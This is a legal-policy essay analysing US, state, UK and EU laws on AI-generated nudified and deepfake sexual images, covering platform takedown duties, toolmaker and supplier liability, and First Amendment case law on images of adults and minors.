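The bill's reach depends on whether the phrase "with intent to disclose it" limits only "possessed" or also "produced". Under the first reading, a victim can sue anyone who makes a forgery. Under the second, a man who makes 80 forgeries and plans to keep them is not liable under that part of the bill. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the positions of members of Congress, summarises the bill according to the first reading. But the bill later refers to consent to "such production or possession with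 intent to disclose", which fits the second reading at least as well. He might still be liable for soliciting and receiving, because a user who asks an online tool for a forgery and downloads the result has arguably done both. Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding a comma and a few words.

According to Semblen, damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could choose actual damages instead, and would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym. Labeling the image as fake would not protect the defendant, though it may do so under the federal criminal law.

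The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reports that Hilton went to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote. Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December without voting, though the bill does not lapse until this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

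### The platform

A victim's most urgent wish is often to get the picture taken down, and only the platform can do that quickly. State legislatures have little power to require this because Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Both of Minnesota's 2023 statutes leave that protection in place. California tried to stop platforms from hosting deceptive AI-generated election content, but a federal judge struck the law down under Section 230 in August 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's article *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025).

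Congress can impose duties that states cannot. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removal requests. It covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Internet access providers and email are exempt. The process works as follows:

1. The victim, or someone authorised to act for the victim, sends a signed written request with contact details. It must locate the image and briefly state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual.
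2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
3. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
4. If it does not reasonably comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful speech. A platform risks a federal penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but it has immunity if it removes a lawful image in good faith because the circumstances made its publication look unlawful. With two days to decide and perhaps thousands of requests, a cautious company will remove most of what people complain about. The Act lacks two safeguards found in copyright law's similar removal system, where the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice and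 a complainant who knowingly misrepresents the facts can owe damages.

The removal duty is also broader than the crime. A prosecutor has to show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to, but a person requesting removal has to show neither. Suppose a newspaper posts a forged nude of a mayoral candidate on social media in a story about who made it, and the image is partly blurred but still meets the definition. The newspaper has probably committed no crime, but the platform must apparently delete the image if the candidate asks.

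Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Haynes Boone's article mentions related worries about vague wording and selective enforcement by the FTC. The Act's structure supports the concern about excessive removal, though a count of wrongful removals would be much better evidence. Giving the person who posted the image a right to reply after its removal would reduce the risk without making victims wait.

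Removal does nothing about images that never reach a platform. A victim has to find an image before asking anyone to delete it, and dedicated nudification sites deliver their images privately to the customer.

### The toolmaker

A law that binds the toolmaker can prevent the image from being made. One company can also block requests from millions of users, which is far cheaper than prosecuting those users one at a time. A legislature can ban only tools designed for nudification, hold every toolmaker liable for what its tool produces, or require reasonable safeguards.

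Minnesota's 2026 ban, which is suspended during xAI's lawsuit, makes toolmakers liable for what their tools produce. It applies to services that let users nudify an identifiable person, with no exception for consent and no mental-state requirement. Indicator puts the possible fine at $500,000 per image. Texas has a narrower rule for site and app owners, whose liability depends on what they knew or how quickly they responded. In 2025, Tennessee outlawed a narrower category of tools, software specifically designed to make child sexual abuse material.

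The United Kingdom also prefers to target design. Its government announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, and in January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the ban would go into the Crime and Policing Bill. As announced, the offence would apply to companies that supply tools designed to make nonconsensual intimate images. Like any law aimed at design, it would set no standard for general-purpose models that were not designed for that use, so it would miss a product like Grok. It would also encourage owners of dedicated nudification sites to add unrelated editing features and present the sites as photo editors.

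The European Union requires safeguards. Its ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A provider, meaning roughly the company that puts an AI system on the market, can violate the ban in two ways. It may offer a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Or it may offer a system with some other purpose that meets both of these conditions:

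- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", which users can get without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such images and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

A general-purpose model therefore stays legal if its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The regulation's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, give examples such as removing sexual material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The safeguards do not have to be perfect, but a provider that learns of a way around them must make reasonable corrections.

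Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would have had trouble passing this test, because so many users got sexualised pictures just by asking that the result was plainly foreseeable and reproducible. Many of those pictures would still fall outside the ban, which covers only sexually explicit activity and listed intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and female breasts. It doesn't cover a picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini, for example.

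Consent makes an image lawful under the European ban. Even a dedicated nudification tool can apparently stay on the market if its maker can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The recitals also exclude cartoonish images, medical simulations made with consent and edits that leave the level of nudity unchanged, such as a new background. A separate ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material has no consent exception.

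Open-weight models are the hardest case. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, argued before the law passed that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, and that open-source developers might need extra protection. The final text partly addresses this concern, since what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a bare model, because it applies to AI "systems" and the AI Act elsewhere treats a model as only a component of one. The Commission may clarify this in guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft runs until January 8, 2027.

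The ban hardly applies to ordinary users. It forbids a "deployer" to use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Whether a student can be punished for nudifying a classmate at home therefore depends on national criminal law.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and left companies free to export systems that are illegal within the EU. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a time to judge the law, but large companies with European offices will probably comply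 long before anonymous site owners do.

The regulation describes itself as a justified and proportionate limit on free expression, a different standard from American strict scrutiny. But its limits are close to those Minnesota's critics want. It covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person with nudity added without that person's consent, and it requires only reasonable measures from makers of general-purpose tools. An American drafter could copy most of this but would need to define "reasonable and adequate" in more detail, because a company facing large penalties would argue that it could not tell in advance what the law required.

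### The suppliers

Owners of dedicated sites may hide their identities, but the sites still need hosting, payment processing and advertising. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, applies to companies that supply services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes. Indicator summarises it as making digital service providers liable if they knowingly serve such tools. The law presumes a violation if a supplier receives sufficient evidence that it is keeping such a service in operation and does not cut it off within 30 days.

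Suppliers are often large, identifiable companies with something to lose, and a site can depend heavily on them, for example for advertising. Indicator reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, traced at least 7,600 ads for nudification tools to a single agency authorised to place ads on Meta's platforms. Meta could have removed all of those ads by cutting off that agency.

The 30-day notice also addresses the complaint that a company cannot know what every customer does. But AB 621 does not cover general-purpose editors, since making deepfakes is not their primary purpose, and a site can move to suppliers that ignore California law. A cautious payment firm might also drop lawful adult businesses, just as a platform might delete lawful pictures, although dropping a customer takes more effort than deleting a post and costs the firm revenue.

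| Law | Who is bound | Act that triggers liability | Mental state | Role of consent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime (adults) | Sharer | Publishing a digital forgery online | Knowing publication; unclear as to consent | Consent to publication prevents liability | Up to 2 years in prison, a fine |
| Minnesota section 617.262 | Sharer | Giving a deepfake to at least one other person | Intentional sharing; knew or should have known consent was missing | Consent to sharing prevents liability | Gross misdemeanor; up to 3 years if aggravated |
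| Minnesota section 604.32 | Sharer | Disseminating a deepfake | Knew consent was missing | Consent to public sharing prevents liability | Damages, profits, up to $100,000 penalty |
| England and Wales, creation offence | Maker | Creating a fabricated intimate image | Intentional creation; no reasonable belief in consent | Consent to creation prevents liability | Criminal penalties |
| DEFIANCE Act (not law) | Sharer, requester and at least some makers | Disclosing, soliciting and receiving, or producing or possessing a forgery | Knew or recklessly disregarded that consent was missing | Consent to the act in question prevents liability | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages |
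| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Platform | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | None specified; must reasonably comply | Requester states that consent was missing | FTC enforcement |
| Minnesota's 2026 ban (suspended) | Toolmaker | Letting users nudify an identifiable person | None | None | Up to $500,000 per image |
| EU ban | Provider; professional user | Offering a system intended for such images or lacking safeguards; using one to make them | Intended purpose or foreseeable outcome; purpose for users | Explicit consent prevents liability, except for child abuse material | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, per Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* |
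| UK ban, as announced | Toolmaker | Supplying a tool designed for nonconsensual intimate images | Depends on final wording | Targets nonconsensual images | Criminal penalties |
| California AB 621 | Supplier | Serving a site whose primary purpose is sexual deepfakes | Knowledge or recklessness; presumed 30 days after evidence | Targets nonconsensual images | Damages and civil penalties |

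## Sexual images of real adults under the First Amendment

A law against nudified pictures of adults faces a constitutional obstacle, whichever party it binds, because the First Amendment protects sexual expression about adults unless it is obscene. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), a case about recorded sex messages sold by telephone, that this protection includes indecent expression. A state can limit its law to unprotected speech, such as obscenity and defamation, or it can cover protected pictures too and try to satisfy strict or intermediate scrutiny. The first approach would miss most nudified pictures. State courts have accepted the second for real intimate photographs, but partly because those photographs were private, a reason that does not extend to fabricated bodies.

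### Why most nudified pictures are not obscene

Under *Miller v. California*, a picture is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, which Minnesota's courts describe as a "morbid, shameful interest in sex".
2. The work shows sexual conduct, as state law specifically defines it, in a patently offensive way.
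3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Suppose a man nudifies a colleague's staff photograph so that it shows her standing naked at her desk. The picture has no serious value, so it meets the third condition. It probably fails the second, because standing naked is not sexual conduct. *Miller* lets states ban lewd displays of the genitals, but the Court held in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) that nudity alone is not enough to make material obscene.

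The consent of the person shown is also irrelevant to whether a picture is obscene. The Vermont Supreme Court explained in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2019) that obscenity laws protect people who do not want to see such material, while laws on intimate images protect the person shown. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota argued that sharing a picture without consent makes it obscene, because doing so is offensive and harms the victim. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument, giving the example of a man who shares a photograph of his wife breastfeeding, with part of a nipple visible, against her wishes. The photograph isn't obscene, even though sharing it may be a crime.

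Fabricated sex scenes are much more likely to be obscene, and half the nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied offered to make them. Prosecutors could use existing obscenity laws against people who distribute them. But community standards vary, and under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) a person may generally keep obscene material at home. A legislature that wants to protect the colleague at her desk needs a justification other than obscenity.

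### Defamation and the power to punish lies

The most obvious legal objection to a nudified picture is that it is false. If a man makes one of a colleague and sends it to her manager as a genuine photograph, he implies that she posed naked at work. She could sue for defamation if the manager believes it and her reputation suffers. As a private person, she would usually have to prove only that he was careless about the truth. A public figure would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that he knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Either standard is easy to meet against the person who made the picture, but someone who forwards it believing it is real may not be liable.

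Defamation law does not cover a picture that nobody else sees, and it is hard to apply when nobody believes the picture is real. If the man posts his creation on a forum devoted to AI fakes, or writes "AI-generated" across it, he has made no factual claim about his colleague's body, though she may be just as humiliated as if he had.

A legislature can't solve this by banning pictures merely because they are false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which a California water board member had been convicted of lying about winning the Medal of Honor. The Court refused to add false statements to the list of unprotected speech, though there was no majority opinion. Four justices distinguished the law from those against fraud and defamation, where the lie causes a legally recognised harm. Two others applied a less demanding test and observed that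 valid laws against lies often require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims.

A well-drafted deepfake law is easier to defend than the law in *Alvarez*, because every picture it covers shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it. In a 2021 decision that the Minnesota Attorney General cites, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota upheld a ban on lying to get into farm buildings because the lie was tied to a legally recognised harm, trespass. A state defending a deepfake law would have to identify a comparable harm, and damage to reputation counts only when somebody believes the picture.

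Challengers can draw a second argument from *Alvarez*, that the remedy for a lie is the truth. Anyone could have looked up whether Alvarez had won the medal. The victim of a fake nude can say that it is fake, which the victim of a real one cannot. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, in *Ex parte Jones* (2021), thought it obvious that victims of real images "cannot counterspeak their way out" of the violation. This is less obvious for fakes but still largely true. A denial rarely reaches everyone who saw the picture, prompts others to look for it, and leaves it in circulation even if everyone believes the denial. An employer who finds the picture in a search may move on to the next applicant.

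### Satire of public figures

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in a pornographic magazine, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take this as fact but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a publication causes without proving a false statement of fact made with actual malice. It refused to make an exception for "outrageous" material because jurors would apply that word according to their own tastes.

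*Falwell* is a serious obstacle to any law that protects politicians from pictures merely because they are humiliating. The Minnesota Attorney General argues that the state's ban on nudification tools avoids this problem because it applies only when a picture is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person shown. On this view, no parody could meet the definition.

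A satirical picture can show an absurd event and still depict a person's body realistically. Indicator reports that one of the pictures in xAI's complaint shows the politicians Chris Christie and JB Pritzker as sumo wrestlers. Nobody would believe that the two men had wrestled, so the picture is parody under *Falwell*. But a viewer could easily believe that they look like that with their clothes off, which is what Minnesota's definition is about.

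An exception for matters of public concern, versions of which appear in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's 2023 deepfake laws, would protect the sumo picture. Such an exception need not expose every famous person to abuse, because courts judge whether speech is of public concern by its content, form and context. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected a church's hateful signs near a soldier's funeral because they addressed national political and moral questions. A fabricated sex scene with an actress doesn't address such a question, even if she is famous.

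### How courts upheld laws against sharing real images

Privacy is the strongest remaining ground, and courts in five states have already accepted it in upholding laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. The courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota expressly refused to declare the images a new category of unprotected speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's brief in the xAI case cites *Casillas* as authority that such images are "constitutionally unprotected", but the court in *Casillas* rejected that argument from the state and upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny. A new law on different images would have to pass scrutiny on its own merits.

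The courts disagreed about which test applies. In Illinois, a woman named Austin sent friends and family a letter about her broken engagement and attached another woman's private sexual pictures, along with texts between that woman and Austin's former fiancé. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny for two independent reasons. First, it considered the law content-neutral because legality depended on how the sharer had obtained and published the picture. Sharing the same picture is legal if the person shown consents. Second, the pictures concerned a purely private matter, and the First Amendment protects speech on private matters less strongly. The vote was 5 to 2, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology.

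The Cato Institute's *Austin v. Illinois* (2020), a brief urging the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, argued that the Illinois court had misunderstood what makes a law content-neutral. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Texas judges, unlike the Illinois court, found their state's law content-based because it punished people for sharing nude and sexual pictures but not for revealing other secrets, and because the harm came from the intimate nature of what the pictures showed. The Texas reasoning is more convincing, and it applies at least as well to nudified pictures. But Courthouse News reported that the decision is not binding precedent because the court chose not to publish it.

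Some scholars favor a third approach. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that judges should weigh speech against privacy, as Justice Stephen Breyer did in some of his opinions, instead of starting from strict scrutiny's presumption that the law is invalid. The Minnesota court avoided the dispute by assuming that strict scrutiny applied and finding that the law satisfied it. Drafters should also assume that strict scrutiny will apply.

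The Vermont court found a compelling interest based on the severe harm to victims, the low constitutional value of purely private speech and a comparison with other private information. The law already punishes people who disclose medical records or Social Security numbers, and the court saw no reason to protect nude photographs less. Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented, writing that the state could not override free speech to protect people "from their own folly", Courthouse News reported. Her objection depends on the victim having taken a risk by making or sending the picture, so it does not apply to nudification, where the victim may only have appeared in a family photograph.

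The laws then had to be narrow enough. The table lists the features that mattered most. In Indiana's case, *State v. Katz* (2022), a man had filmed his girlfriend during sex and sent the video to someone else.

| Case | Scrutiny | What the sharer had to know about consent | Other features that saved the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren* (Vermont) | Strict | Knew it was missing | Intent to harm or profit; harm to a reasonable person; expectation of privacy; exception for public concern |
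| *Austin* (Illinois) | Intermediate | Knew or should have known | Intentional sharing; image obtained in circumstances that showed it was private; exception for lawful public purposes |
| *Casillas* (Minnesota) | Strict, by assumption | Knew or should have known | Intentional sharing; expectation of privacy; seven exemptions, including news, art and science |
| *Jones* (Texas) | Strict | Knew or recklessly ignored the risk | Expectation of privacy; actual harm; sharer revealed who was shown |
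| *Katz* (Indiana) | Strict | Knew or should have known | Image came directly from the person shown, or the sharer recorded it in that person's presence |

Every law in the table made the absence of consent an element of the crime. The law is less settled on how much the sharer must know about that absence. The Minnesota Court of Appeals had struck down the law in *Casillas* because it punished negligence about consent and did not require intent to harm. The state's supreme court reversed, reasoning that nobody would break the law by accident, since the sharing itself had to be intentional and anyone in doubt could ask permission. The Texas statute specified no mental state for consent, so the Texas court read one in to avoid the serious constitutional doubts that strict liability would have raised. Drafters should specify the required mental state in the statute, and recklessness is a safer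 choice than negligence.

Requiring an expectation of privacy also limited what the law could punish. In *VanBuren*, a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to a man she was not in a relationship with. The defendant got into his Facebook account, posted the pictures publicly and threatened to ruin the woman. The court upheld the statute but ruled for the defendant because the state had no evidence that the man had promised to keep the pictures private or that the woman had asked him to.

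Defendants also argued that letting victims sue would restrict speech less than prosecution. A Vermont trial judge agreed, but the higher courts did not. The Illinois court observed that lawsuits are expensive, rarely get the pictures removed and often end with a defendant who can't pay. The Minnesota court added that the Constitution limits civil penalties for speech as much as criminal ones, and that criminal defendants have better procedural protections. A state that chooses large civil penalties for nudification therefore still faces First Amendment review.

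### Whether the reasoning covers fabricated images

Courts have been slow to rule on how far these decisions extend to fakes. In September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which the appeals court suspended a month later. He found that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, but he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) had also relied on a lack of irreparable harm when it refused to suspend the state's law on election deepfakes, which does not concern sexual images.

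A legislature can copy most of the features that led courts to uphold the older laws. It can require an identifiable person, intentional sharing, and knowledge or recklessness about consent, and it can exempt news, medicine, police work and matters of public concern. Requiring an expectation of privacy would make little sense, because the original photograph is often public and the software invented the nude body rather than revealing the real one. Congress left this requirement out of the federal crime for forgeries. Indiana's law would exclude nearly all nudified pictures, because the person shown did not make the image and was not present when the software made it.

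A challenger would argue that the earlier cases rested on this missing element. The Vermont and Illinois courts relied on more than a century of privacy law, especially the right to sue over the disclosure of private facts, and a fake discloses no such facts. The closest traditional claim is "false light", which covers publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, and courts have been warier of it. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court held that people suing over false reports about them on matters of public interest must prove that the publisher knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

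Minnesota case law helps the challenger. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), a shop employee had allegedly circulated a real photograph of two women naked in a shower. The state's supreme court recognised their right to sue over the disclosure of private facts, but refused to recognise false-light claims, partly because they might inhibit free speech. *Casillas* quotes *Lake* on how private a person's naked body is. The challenger would say that a nudified image discloses no private fact, which leaves only falsity and distress as grounds for restricting it. *Alvarez* holds that falsity is not enough, and *Falwell* holds the same about a public figure's distress. A mandatory label would address the deception while restricting less speech.

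The state's best reply is that the privacy cases were about control over one's own sexual exposure, and that a convincing fake takes away the same control. *Casillas* describes victims who suffered post-traumatic stress or lost jobs, and employers who set aside applications after an internet search. An employer who sees a realistic fake reacts the same way. The Minnesota Attorney General compares a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo with a clothed person whom software puts into one without consent, though the two pictures may show equally little clothing.

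The state can also argue that private falsehoods have never had much protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), which the Vermont and Illinois rulings relied on, a credit agency falsely told a few subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. The Supreme Court made it easier for the builder to recover damages because the report was of no public concern. The 1890 article that launched American privacy law, by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, was concerned with false portrayals as well as true facts. It condemned portrayals of a woman "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination", a description that fits nudified pictures.

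The state has the better argument when someone shares a realistic, unlabelled fake of a private person without consent. Such a picture can damage a reputation as defamation does, and it contributes nothing to public debate. A law limited to those pictures, with a clear mental-state requirement and the usual exceptions, would probably survive strict scrutiny.

Labelled fakes are a closer question because they deceive nobody, so the state would have to show that losing control over one's sexual image is a compelling harm in itself. None of the five courts had to decide that, because the pictures before them were real. A legislature that wants to cover labelled fakes should put them in a separate provision, so that the rest of the law could remain in force if a court rejected it. It should also collect evidence from victims whose pictures everyone knew to be fake.

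The case is even weaker when the maker never shares the picture, as it is disputed whether that does any harm. The five decisions are of little help here because each upheld a law against showing a picture to someone else.

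## Sexual images of minors under the First Amendment

Governments have much more power over sexual images when the person shown is a child. They can ban a photograph of child sexual abuse without proving that it is obscene, and they can imprison someone who only keeps it at home. The Supreme Court allowed this mainly because taking such a photograph requires abusing a real child. Nudification software needs only an innocent picture, so courts have had to decide whether the same rule applies when nobody abused a child to make the image. The federal appeals courts disagree, and the one that covers Minnesota has taken the view least favorable to prosecutors.

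### Why child pornography is unprotected

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a man had sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. New York's highest court threw out his conviction, partly because the state's law was broad enough to cover medical books. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, whether or not it is obscene. Judge Costa, in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020), a later appeals decision, lists the Court's five reasons:

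1. The government has a compelling interest in children's physical and psychological well-being.
2. The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them adds to the harm.
3. Selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse children.
4. They have little or no value as expression.
5. The Court had already excluded other speech whose harm overwhelmingly outweighed its value, such as libel of private people.

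A nudified picture of a child can damage the child's reputation and well-being, even though it does not record abuse and selling it does not pay anyone to commit abuse. Most of the later disagreement is about whether that damage is enough to remove First Amendment protection.

Two other Supreme Court cases set the rules for private possession, as Judge Lee recounts in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an appeals decision published by Law.co. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's house, and the Court held that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), police found four sexual photographs of adolescents in a man's home. The Court refused to apply *Stanley* because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for such images, whereas Georgia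 had been trying to protect Stanley's mind from obscenity.

### Why wholly synthetic images are different

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to sexually explicit pictures that only appear to show a minor. The new wording covered films with young-looking adult actors and computer-generated pictures of children who do not exist. The Supreme Court struck down this wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that such images record no crime, that making them creates no victims, and that the ban threatened serious work, such as a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors.

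The government had offered four justifications, and the Court rejected all of them:

| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers can use the images to seduce children | The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might see it |
| The images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection |
| Synthetic images help sustain the market for real ones | If the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing real children |
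| Prosecutors will be unable to prove that a picture shows a real child | The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The problem of proof has become much more serious since 2002 because generated images can now look real. Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated this in a separate opinion, where he wrote that if technology ever made real child pornography impossible to prosecute, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting some narrow category of lawful images.

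The 1996 law also covered morphed images, made by altering innocent pictures of real children. The challengers did not contest that provision, so the Court did not rule on it. It remarked only that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are therefore closer to the images in *Ferber*. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether they are close enough to lose First Amendment protection.

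### The two federal provisions

The federal definition of child pornography covers morphed images in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8)(C). An image qualifies if someone created, adapted or modified it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. *US v. Hotaling* (Restani, 2011) quotes the definition of an identifiable minor. The person must be recognisable by face, likeness or another feature such as a birthmark, and must have been a minor either when the image was made or in the original picture. A sexual image of a 30-year-old woman can therefore qualify if someone made it from a photograph of her at 15. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity, and the definition applies to crimes including distribution, receipt and possession.

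Congress wrote the other provision, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, in 2003 to replace part of what the Court had struck down. It covers any kind of sexually explicit picture of a minor, even one who does not exist, if the picture is obscene. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children in it are real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in March 2026 asking the Supreme Court to review the case, which they say involved a hand-drawn cartoon of no real person.

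The two provisions overlap, so a prosecutor could charge a morphed image of a real child in a graphic sex scene as child pornography, obscenity or both. The obscenity charge is harder to prove but avoids the constitutional dispute over morphed images.

### Whether a nude picture is enough

Many nudified pictures of children may fall outside both provisions, because both require "sexually explicit conduct". That term covers sex acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area, but not of breasts. If a boy nudifies a classmate's yearbook portrait and the result shows her naked from the waist up, he has probably not made child pornography under federal law.

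A full-length nude is a harder case. In *United States v. Matthew Rouse* (2019), Judge Colloton observed that it may be legal for an adult to put an unclothed child on a bed, but that producing and distributing images with a lascivious exhibition of the child's genitals is a crime. The child does not have to do anything sexual. Costa cites the case of a man who hid a camera in a bathroom and cropped the pictures of his stepdaughters to focus on their genitals. The appeals court upheld his conviction.

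The hidden-camera case helps prosecutors because the lasciviousness came from the person who made the pictures. They could argue that the same is true when someone has software invent a child's genitals. The defence would answer that the resulting image shows a child simply standing there, which is only nudity. The definition's meaning is still disputed even for real photographs, and in January Selig asked the Supreme Court to consider it in another case from the Eighth Circuit (*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

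The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly fills this gap. It makes it a crime to publish a digital forgery of a minor with intent to humiliate or harass the minor or to arouse anyone, and it covers forgeries that show a teenage girl's bare breasts. But it covers only publishing, as it does for forgeries of adults.

A state can cover all of these pictures by listing body parts instead of sexual conduct, as Minnesota's ban does. But some of the pictures will fall outside the category of speech that *Ferber* left unprotected, so the state has to justify restricting them. Its interest in children's well-being would make this easier to do than for pictures of adults.

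### Three appeals courts that treat morphed images as unprotected

The federal appeals courts for the Second, Sixth and Fifth Circuits have held that the First Amendment does not protect sexually explicit morphed images of real children. Each court's decisions bind the federal trial courts in its own group of states.

John Hotaling put the faces of six girls onto pictures of naked and partly naked women. He had copied one girl's photographs from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the others came from pictures that his daughters and their friends had taken. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had shared the results. He argued that the images only recorded his fantasies and that no child had taken part in anything sexual.

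The Second Circuit upheld Hotaling's conviction for possession in 2011. Judge Restani wrote that the underlying question is whether an image affects the interests of an actual minor. The girls were the only recognisable people in the pictures, so their reputations were at risk, and they suffered from knowing that an adult they trusted had exploited them. The court was also troubled that Hotaling had added the girls' real names to many pictures and formatted some for a website. It is unclear how much this mattered, because the court's conclusion would also cover someone who had done neither.

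Dean Boland, the defendant in the Sixth Circuit's case, had a much more sympathetic motive. He was a lawyer and technology expert who testified for people accused of child pornography offences. To show that the accused might not have known they were looking at real children, he edited stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, into sexual scenes and displayed the images in three criminal cases. The girls' parents sued, and Sutton (2012), in *Doe et al. v. Boland*, upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, the minimum under a federal statute that doesn't require victims to prove the amount of their losses.

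Boland argued that a morphed image harms a child only if the child finds out about it. Sutton replied that the same could be said of real child pornography, and that creating the images and first showing them had already harmed the girls. He added that nobody needs a morphed image to make an artistic point, since an adult actor or an invented child would look the same to the audience. This is a good answer to the worry about *Romeo and Juliet*, because under a ban on morphed images a filmmaker could still tell any story without using a real child's face.

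In the Fifth Circuit's case, a technician repairing Clifford Mecham's computer found thousands of pictures of naked adults with children's faces. Police recovered more than 30,000 files, all showing Mecham's granddaughters. The youngest was four in the photographs he used. He said he wanted to get back at his family because his daughter had stopped him from seeing the children. He had emailed some videos to the oldest girl, but prosecutors charged him only with possession.

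Mecham made an argument that neither of the earlier courts had addressed. In *United States v. Stevens*, its 2010 decision on depictions of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court had explained *Ferber* as a case about speech integral to criminal conduct, because producing child pornography requires abusing children. Mecham reasoned that an image made without abuse must therefore be protected.

Costa acknowledged that both sides had reasoned arguments but rejected Mecham's for two reasons. First, the Supreme Court had repeatedly relied on the reputational and emotional harm to children, and it was unlikely to have abandoned that reasoning in one paragraph of a case about animal videos. Second, if only records of abuse were unprotected, many long-standing prosecutions over real photographs, such as those from hidden cameras, would be in doubt. The second reason is stronger, though hidden-camera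 photographs, unlike Mecham's images, show real children's bodies.

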